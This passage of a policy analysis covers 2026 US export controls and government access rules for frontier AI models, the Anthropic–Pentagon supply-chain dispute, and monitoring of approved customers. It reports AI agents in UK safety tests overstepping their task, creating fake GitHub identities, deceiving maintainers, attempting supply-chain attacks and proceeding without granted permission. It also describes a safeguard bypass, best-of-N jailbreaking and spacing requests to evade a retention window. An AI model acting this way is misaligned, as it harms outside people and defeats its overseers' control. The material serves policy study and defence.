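The government's best argument is that the model's answers could themselves contain controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Under this argument, a foreign user who obtains working attack code from a model has received controlled technology, wherever the weights are. The department could then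 argue that it had to block access in advance because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers.

The department could also argue that access lets foreign laboratories extract the technology gradually through distillation, which uses a model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this with Claude. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

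The argument about answers avoids that problem, but it fits the June letter badly. The letter named the two models without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Most of Fable 5's answers also have nothing to do with cyberattacks. The argument would support a control on a defined category of answers much better than a ban on all use of the model by foreigners.

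The published arguments give the department a good case for controlling weights, an arguable one for controlling certain answers, and a weak one for treating every use of a hosted model as an export. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, but this did not resolve the question. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish technical thresholds in an existing temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would know in advance which models concern the government.

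### The reported bypass

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's post of 30 June. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had described the findings as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and had not mentioned the code.

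Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost no danger. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic said the technique had got through only this safety margin.

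If those tests are accurate, the answers in Amazon's report added very little risk. They are weaker evidence of what the same technique might have produced against harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, but the company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion.

Lutnick's first letter did not explain why the controls were necessary. The fullest account of the government's side is from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as relayed by Rozenshtein. Sacks says a trusted partner demonstrated a serious bypass, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how the government dealt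 with Anthropic. The House members asked whether officials had first requested a voluntary fix.

Another reason may have been fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a report that officials had this fear, but the report rests on one source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Semafor separately reported US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

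A concern about China would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had access without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a bypass of those safeguards gave them nothing new. Alternatively, the department may have included both models only because they share the same underlying system.

Outside experts who commented were mostly sceptical. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Associated Press, in AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said "pretty much nobody" in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis. Hoefer mentions a researcher who had seen the underlying work and considered it defensive. These opinions are useful evidence because they don't depend on Anthropic's own tests, but neither expert would have known what classified evidence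 the government held.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. The new classifier also interrupted more of ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging work, and the bypass it closed may have mattered little.

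### Two ideas of dangerous capability

The underlying disagreement is about what should trigger a control. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach from a capability-based one. Under the incremental approach, the government asks what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, which is its marginal risk. Anthropic's defence depends on this approach, because Anthropic says other models could produce the same results.

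Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a control even if other models have it, which could restrict far more models. Hoefer nevertheless takes the approach seriously, because a government can't recall a capability once it has spread and may not be able to wait for proof that it is new. The approach is also easier to administer, since officials only have to test the model under review.

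A sudden directive against one company fits neither approach well. Controlling only Anthropic's models did little to keep the ability from adversaries if it was already widespread. If the ability alone was enough to justify the directive, the government needed to explain why it left other models with comparable skills available.

A common scale for bypasses would narrow the disagreement by giving officials and developers a specific score to argue about. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn the technique. But all four companies develop AI models or sell access to them, and if they control the scale, they might set the threshold for serious action too high.

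### The restricted variant came back first

The order in which the two models returned surprised many people:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 named US organisations |
| 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

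For several days, approved organisations could use the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while nobody could use the version designed to be safe for the public. This makes no sense if the variants are judged only by which requests they will answer.

It makes more sense if the government had lost confidence in the classifiers. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so the classifiers were the main barrier between an unknown user and the underlying model, and any customer could exploit a failure. The government could examine the list of organisations that would get Mythos 5 before any of them had access, so the danger from that model depended on who was on the list.

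This explains why officials might approve Mythos 5 first, but whether keeping Fable 5 offline for so long was justified depends on how serious the bypass was. If the second letter had covered Fable 5, Anthropic could also have offered it to the same organisations straight away, since those organisations had just received permission to use a less restricted version of the same model.

### OpenAI's government-approved customers

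On the day the second letter arrived, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of customers (roughly 20, according to AsiaOne). OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. If Bloomberg is right, the government could veto any customer.

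These restrictions applied to a general-release model with its safeguards on. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks. The company accepted the restrictions for a few weeks but objected to making them "the long-term default", saying this would keep the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

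OpenAI's objection has merit, but OpenAI is not neutral, because any launch delay costs it sales. It also chooses which customers can use its most permissive models. However, a customer that one developer rejects can try another, while the government can restrict all of a company's customers at once.

OpenAI could in principle have refused the officials' request. But two weeks earlier, the same government had made Anthropic's newest models unavailable with a single letter, and any developer deciding whether to cooperate would have known that. The voluntary framework was also unfinished, so there were no published rules on how long the preview could last or how officials would assess a customer.

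### The position in December 2026

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed the main uncertainties as the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether participation would really be voluntary. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

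On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction from June's plan for government review. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

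None of those four commitments gives officials a say in choosing customers. On 3 December, the companies and the White House set dates for carrying out the commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December and aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. The government's public role has therefore shifted from approving access to encouraging companies to supervise themselves, although officials could still send another "is informed" letter.

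For individual customers, the arrangement closest to June's approvals is Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, where the company and the US government review applications jointly. It is much narrower than the June controls because it covers only the most dangerous security work, not the general models. The case for government involvement is also stronger for this tier, because officials may know about threats to critical systems that Anthropic does not.

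However, joint review can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If an applicant is rejected, Anthropic and the government can each blame the other. The applicant needs to know which agency took part, who objected, and whether Anthropic or the agency can approve the application alone.

### Access for allies

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. The June directive made no exception for allied governments, so under its terms British officials needed a licence to use a model that some of them had just examined. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had set back allies' cyber capabilities. Semafor reported that European officials had expressed frustration at depending on decisions in Washington.

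The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since gained access to Mythos 5. The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026) reported the European Commission's confirmation on 10 September, three months after the model's launch. The article doesn't describe the terms of access or any role Washington played, so it shows that an allied body can obtain access, but not that allies can rely on getting it.

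The delay matters because ENISA and similar bodies protect systems that American companies also use. If hospitals in Boston and Berlin run the same flawed software, an attacker can exploit the flaw in either place. Keeping the model from the German defenders makes the Boston hospital safer only if the restriction also keeps the model from an attacker.

Access that depends on another government's approval is also hard to plan around. An allied agency could train its staff on Mythos 5 and then lose access overnight, as every customer did in June. Agencies that can't accept this risk have a reason to use open-weight models, even if less capable, because no American official can switch them off.

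### What a government can contribute

A government may have intelligence about which tools hostile states already have. A developer estimating marginal risk has to guess this, and a wrong guess can lead it to approve a dangerous unlock. Officials could tell the developer, for example, that a certain capability would be new to a particular adversary, without revealing how they know. The NSA's classified benchmark could serve this purpose if the agency shares enough of the results with developers, as the June order allows.

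A government also has powers that no company has. It can apply one rule to every American developer, so a cautious company doesn't lose customers to a careless rival. It can prosecute people who misuse a model, and the order told the Attorney General to prioritise such cases. Voters and courts can in principle hold officials to account, while most people who might suffer from misuse have no influence over a developer's board.

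In June, the government made little use of these advantages in public. It presented no classified finding, even in summary, and restricted one company by directive and another by request. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can already test models with their safeguards removed. But no published standard links test results to particular restrictions.

### Secrecy and political favour

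Publishing a method of bypassing safeguards would help criminals, so the government had reason to keep the technique secret. It could still have published its legal reasoning, the kind of harm it feared and the conditions for restoring access. Customers would then have known whether to wait or switch to another model. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Reuters that nobody knew how the government had chosen the approved companies or why it had excluded the others.

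That uncertainty invites suspicion of favouritism. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after contract talks broke down. When the government imposed the controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

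Other evidence suggests the directive was not simply a vendetta. Officials were already negotiating in April to use Mythos Preview inside the government despite the dispute, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). OpenAI also had to limit its launch, and the Commerce Department restored approved users' access to Mythos 5 within two weeks. The public record can't establish what motivated the directive, but an official who wanted to punish a company could have used the same procedure without outsiders being able to tell.

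Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived. A company may prefer a slow statutory process because it delays restrictions, so Congress would need to allow for emergencies. It could let officials suspend a model at once but require them to give written reasons within days and have someone independent confirm the decision.

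### Nationality as a test of risk

The June directive sorted people by citizenship and residence, which are poor evidence of what someone will do with a model. Suppose 4,000 of a model's 10,000 users are foreign nationals, and 20 users are malicious, 12 of them foreign. Excluding all foreign nationals stops those 12 malicious users and leaves the other 8 with access. It also shuts out 3,988 honest people, or about 332 for each malicious user stopped. The screening check in the earlier hypothetical stopped 18 of 20 malicious applicants and rejected only about 28 honest applicants for each malicious one it stopped.

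The figures are invented, and a defender of the directive could reply that it was meant to stop foreign intelligence services, whose misuse might do far more damage than ordinary crime. Stopping each of the 12 would then be more valuable. But an intelligence service can get around a nationality rule by recruiting an American, taking over an American company's account or setting up a company in the United States, so the rule is easiest to enforce against people who are truthful about their nationality.

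Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the weaknesses that worried the government, and that over time it could drive away the foreign talent on which American developers depend. Lutnick's second letter dealt with the immediate problem by exempting foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations. The exemption gave more weight to the organisation's security and the person's role than to nationality, which is closer to how the developers' own programmes work.

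## The government as customer

The US government helps decide who can use the most powerful relaxed variants, and it also wants them for its own work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the agency itself began using Claude Mythos Preview around April, according to press reports that a federal court later cited. An agency with both roles could understate a model's dangers to keep its own access, or overstate them to keep the model from others.

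The overlap also makes it harder for the developer to refuse when officials ask for a variant it considers unsafe, because those officials can restrict its sales, as they did in June.

### Technical safeguards and contractual limits

An agency can get a model's technical safeguards relaxed without changing the contractual limits on its use, or the reverse. Technical safeguards stop the model from giving certain answers, while contractual limits are the customer's promises not to use the model for certain purposes, regardless of what it can answer.

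The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, describes the limits on Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The department has used them since March 2025. They don't have the commercial version's real-time blocks, only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores.

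The contractual limits were also looser. By January 2026, the usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two bans and couldn't see how the department used the model.

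In 2025, Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A contract permitting every lawful use would not have prevented the refusals, because a classifier responds to the request regardless of the customer's legal rights.

When verified public-sector teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, Amazon's government cloud region, Anthropic relaxes the technical safeguards only for cyber defence. Anthropic says GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos for work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting weapons and military data. The consultancy Booz Allen says one analyst used the earlier Mythos Preview to review 138 code repositories in 12 days, and estimates that the work would otherwise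 have taken a larger team several months.

Other agencies have less specialised options. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reported in September that the general-release Fable 5.1 was available to them and that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos in classified environments.

OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Defense Department in February 2026. The district court's order quotes an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, and the order doesn't explain how the layer works. In January, Hegseth had instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which would include contracts with Google and OpenAI. Such a clause can coexist with technical safeguards, so an agency might have a contractual right to use a model for a task the model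 refuses.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The department objected to depending on a supplier's consent. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said Anthropic was effectively demanding "an operational veto" and that the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to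 one of the bans. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Even so, a commander can't sensibly rely on phoning a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security and let the department exclude it from sensitive contracts. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

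Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department formalised the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two laws

The department had relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results:

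| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Alternatives to exclusion | No sign that the department had considered any | Department could choose a "clean break" |
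| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No causal link to public criticism |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that the 2018 act doesn't require one. The court found that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the word should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, as the terms around it do.

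The courts also disagreed about why the department acted, and differences in wording don't explain that disagreement. The appeals court noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and turned against the company only when Anthropic rejected a contract term. The district court relied on the officials' own statements, which repeatedly cited Anthropic's conduct in the press. Both courts may be partly right. The department would probably have dropped Claude over the contract alone, but a contract dispute doesn't explain why Hegseth told contractors to end even unrelated business with the company.

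The appeals court's reading matters for any developer that sells to the government, because it means refusal training, a standard safeguard, can support a designation if officials also find that exclusion is necessary for national security. Seventeen former security officials urged the court to reconsider, warning that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

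The case was still open at the end of November. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

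### Elected governments and unwilling suppliers

The department's best argument is that defence policy should be democratically accountable. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If each supplier forbids the lawful operations it dislikes, unelected companies gain a say in defence policy. The military would also have to plan around different rules for every model it buys. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

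Anthropic replied that it was judging its product, not the department's operations. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a developer is well placed to know how its model fails. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth said there were many suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the government from doing anything lawful. That defence would be much weaker if only one company could supply the capability, or if every supplier refused.

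Anthropic's expertise supports its position on weapons better than its position on surveillance. The company did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a question of reliability. But its main concern was that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, and a developer has no special authority on that subject.

The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. An elected government can decide that an operation should go ahead, but that doesn't entitle it to a particular company's help. It needs to know that a supplier won't interfere after delivery, and the district court found that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems. The department also tests each new Claude model before using it. The two sides could therefore agree on written limits before delivery, and the department wouldn't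 need Anthropic's approval during operations. If they couldn't agree, they could end the contract in the ordinary way. The remaining risk, which the department said it feared, is a hidden restriction that the tests miss.

### Checks on secret use

Secrecy makes misuse hard for outsiders to notice. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, reporters and researchers can't enter a classified system, and someone whose data an agency has searched may never find out. Enforcing a contractual ban on mass surveillance therefore depends on the customer reporting its own breach.

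Inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, can examine classified work. Claude Gov's stored risk scores could give an inspector general a starting point, even though Anthropic can't see them. But the Inspector General Act allows the defense secretary to halt an investigation on national security grounds, and the inspector general must then notify Congress.

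Congressional committees can demand classified briefings, but this power only helps if they use it. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell them which less intrusive measures he had considered before excluding Anthropic. He sent six identical notices that omitted this, and Congress didn't ask for more, even though the press was covering the dispute closely. Committees are even less likely to notice a gap in a report on a secret programme.

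The courts did better, because the lawsuit in California forced the department to produce its reasons, a four-page memo. Michael had written it after the public announcement, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's regulations assign such assessments to its intelligence chief. But a court can act only if somebody sues. Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford lawyers, while targets of secret surveillance usually don't know about it and can't afford to sue. Judges may also be reluctant to intervene. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, citing the risks of judicial management "during an active military conflict".

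Contract terms could fill some of the gaps. A developer could require an agency to save its prompts, let the inspector general compare them with the agreed limits, and send the relevant committees a count of breaches. None of this would reveal an operation to the company. But the agency would have to accept the terms, and a department that demands "all lawful uses" may see them as another form of supplier control.

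### Domestic surveillance

"Any lawful use" works well as a rule when the law already addresses what a model makes possible. Surveillance is a difficult case because the cost of labour has often limited what agencies could do with information they lawfully held. Suppose an agency lawfully holds location records for 1 million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits and contacts. Analysing everyone would take 500 analysts about a year, so the agency would examine only people it had reason to suspect. If a model could do this in a week, the agency could profile everyone without any change in the law.

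In that situation, "lawful" means only that Congress has not yet considered the question. And the agency's own lawyers would usually decide what the law allows, often in secret.

A supplier's ban on "mass surveillance" is hard to apply because the term has no obvious threshold, and a strict reading could stop analysts from searching foreign intelligence that happens to include Americans' messages. The company could also change the definition without asking anyone. It would be better for Congress to set limits on analysis as well as collection. Until it does, a supplier has good reason to refuse this use, as long as it states the limit precisely and the government remains free to buy elsewhere.

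### Offensive cyber operations

The usage policy for defence work already allowed offensive cyber operations, and the department and Anthropic did not disagree about them. The department could get permission for a purpose that no verified company can pursue, because the Cyber Verification Program bans destructive attacks in every tier.

The case for the exception is that a state can have legal authority to attack another state's systems, while a company almost never does. But an operation that is legal under US law may be a crime in the target's country. The people affected there can't vote in US elections and would struggle to bring a case in a US court, so the democratic argument for deferring to the government doesn't apply to them.

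A lawful instruction also doesn't guarantee a lawful result. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 43 experiments on Mythos 5's cyber capabilities. In 9 of them, the model took actions outside its authorised scope that affected real people and organisations. These were tests, not military operations, and Claude Gov may behave differently. But if a model sometimes strays from its target, a commander who authorises an attack on a military server could damage a hospital. The supplier's test results therefore matter even if it doesn't object to the operation.

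Attack tools can also be stolen. In 2017 criminals and hostile states used an exploit taken from the National Security Agency to spread damaging software around the world, including to British hospitals. An agency that uses a relaxed variant to find flaws must choose whether to report them for repair or keep them secret for later attacks. "Any lawful use" permits both, but secrecy leaves everyone who runs the software exposed, including the organisations that Project Glasswing is trying to protect.

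## Monitoring use after access is granted

A customer can pass every entry check and still cause harm later, so developers also monitor how approved customers use a relaxed variant. They need a way to end access when something goes wrong.

### Five ways an approval can fail

| Failure | Record that could reveal it | Control that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved user turns malicious | The user's targets over several weeks, compared with the list of authorised tests | A colleague's approval for each new target |
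| An intruder steals credentials | Sign-in times, devices and locations, sudden changes in use | Phishing-resistant sign-in, short-lived credentials |
| A customer passes its access to clients | User lists, the workspace behind each request | Separate workspaces and separate approval for client work |
| A rival trains a model on the answers | Volume and variety of requests across accounts | A distillation classifier, limits on volume |
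| The model acts beyond its task | The commands it ran and the systems it contacted | Network limits, approvals that software enforces |

An approved user who turns malicious is the hardest to notice, because they sign in normally and ask for things their access tier permits. Often only the target changes, and the customer is better placed than the developer to check it, because the customer knows which tests its clients have authorised and the developer usually doesn't.

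A thief with stolen credentials may behave differently from the real user, but only a record of use over time will show the difference. For its two higher security tiers, Anthropic requires customers on its developer console to turn off access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model. It recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead, so that stolen ones soon stop working.

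Requests that mention many organisations' systems may come from a customer that passes its access to clients, but an independent bug bounty hunter's requests look the same. Anthropic asks console customers to keep client traffic in a separate workspace without relaxed access. On its Team plans, access covers everyone in the organisation, so those customers can't serve clients until Anthropic approves the service.

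Distillation is more dangerous with a relaxed variant, because a rival's model could learn from answers that the general release blocks. Anthropic's verification programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the distillation classifier should still apply. Distillation is hard to distinguish from legitimate use, though, since a company scanning a large codebase also sends many varied requests.

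The prompts may look innocent even when the model exceeds its task, so a reviewer needs to see how the model used its tools and which outside systems, if any, it contacted.

### The Mythos Preview case

In the best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model, members of a private online group began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since, Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

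The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. It reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and it still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment. According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access extended further.

These accounts all depend on Bloomberg's reporting, but the demonstration makes the basic claim credible. The group never applied for access, so stricter vetting of Glasswing partners would not have stopped it. Anthropic also has to control and monitor its contractors' accounts. The group could still use the model weeks later, which suggests that Anthropic had either not noticed the access or not yet found its source.

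Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also reports misuse involving the stolen credentials of business customers. It gives no number and doesn't mention whether any of those customers had a relaxed variant.

### When the model exceeds its task

The strongest evidence that a model can attack outsiders without being asked comes from a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave a cybersecurity challenge to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

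The agents created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, deceived software maintainers and sent misleading emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026). In October, Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour in the test severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

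The researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 independent failures. The share of runs affected is a better measure. It was 8% overall but differed widely between models. The Chinese news report mentioned earlier gives 9 affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. If both counts describe the same tests, 21% of Mythos 5's runs were affected, compared with 1 of the 79 runs by all the other models together.

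The institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

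Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes runs in which Astra asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Socket sells software security, but it attributes this finding to outside evaluations that OpenAI disclosed. If an agent can continue without an answer, telling it to wait for approval is not enough, and the surrounding software has to block the action until somebody approves it.

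Vetting users doesn't remove this risk, because it can arise even when the user has done nothing wrong. In the July tests, the institute's agents targeted strangers, although the institute is a government body with expert staff and a legitimate purpose and would pass almost any entry check. A trustworthy user may notice the problem sooner and report it, but can't prevent it through good intentions alone.

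It is harder to say how often this would happen in ordinary use. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, describes the July test conditions as deliberately permissive, with internet access and no filters against cyber misuse. Those conditions are a poor guide to the general-release models, which have their classifiers on, but are closer to what approved Mythos 5 customers get, since Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for them.

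Even so, multiplying 8% or 29.2% by the number of customer sessions would not give a reliable estimate of how many involve overstepping. Many approved customers examine their own code and have no reason to let an agent contact strangers. The agents in July had a difficult attack problem to solve, which may have made overstepping more likely. The Astra test also simulated a version that OpenAI had not yet released, and a model may behave differently in a simulation.

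OpenAI reports that in its own realistic browsing and workplace tests, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both this and the institute's result can be true, because the tasks were different. OpenAI's tests are more relevant to a customer who wants help with office work, and the institute's are more relevant to one who plans to run an attack agent.

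The most useful protection for the second customer is to restrict which outside systems the agent can reach. Anthropic requires these network controls only in its two higher tiers.

### Why developers store requests

A classifier that checks one request at a time will miss some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. Anyone who looked at all 300 together would recognise the attack immediately.

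Larger operations can span several sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Since 9 June, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It also requires retention for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, including approved users of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

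Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the protections for this data. By default, no employee can read it. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and the system records each access in a log that they can't change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These are Anthropic's own statements, and an outsider would have to examine the log to confirm them.

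Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that the company argues only that data should be stored for "a meaningful period of time". A few hours of data would be enough to catch 300 variations of one prompt, but a patient spy might work for months.

Suppose that an attack needs 40 requests and the monitoring system raises an alarm at 10 related requests within 30 days. An attacker who sends one request every four days will never have more than 8 in the window. The attack succeeds, but it takes 156 days instead of an afternoon. Retention is still useful because defenders have five more months to repair the flaw. The figures are invented, but an attacker with enough time can avoid any fixed window in the same way.

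### Exemptions from retention

The June rule was unpopular with businesses that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester told them in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that using a Mythos-class model would override those agreements for that traffic. Anthropic had warned that the policy posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

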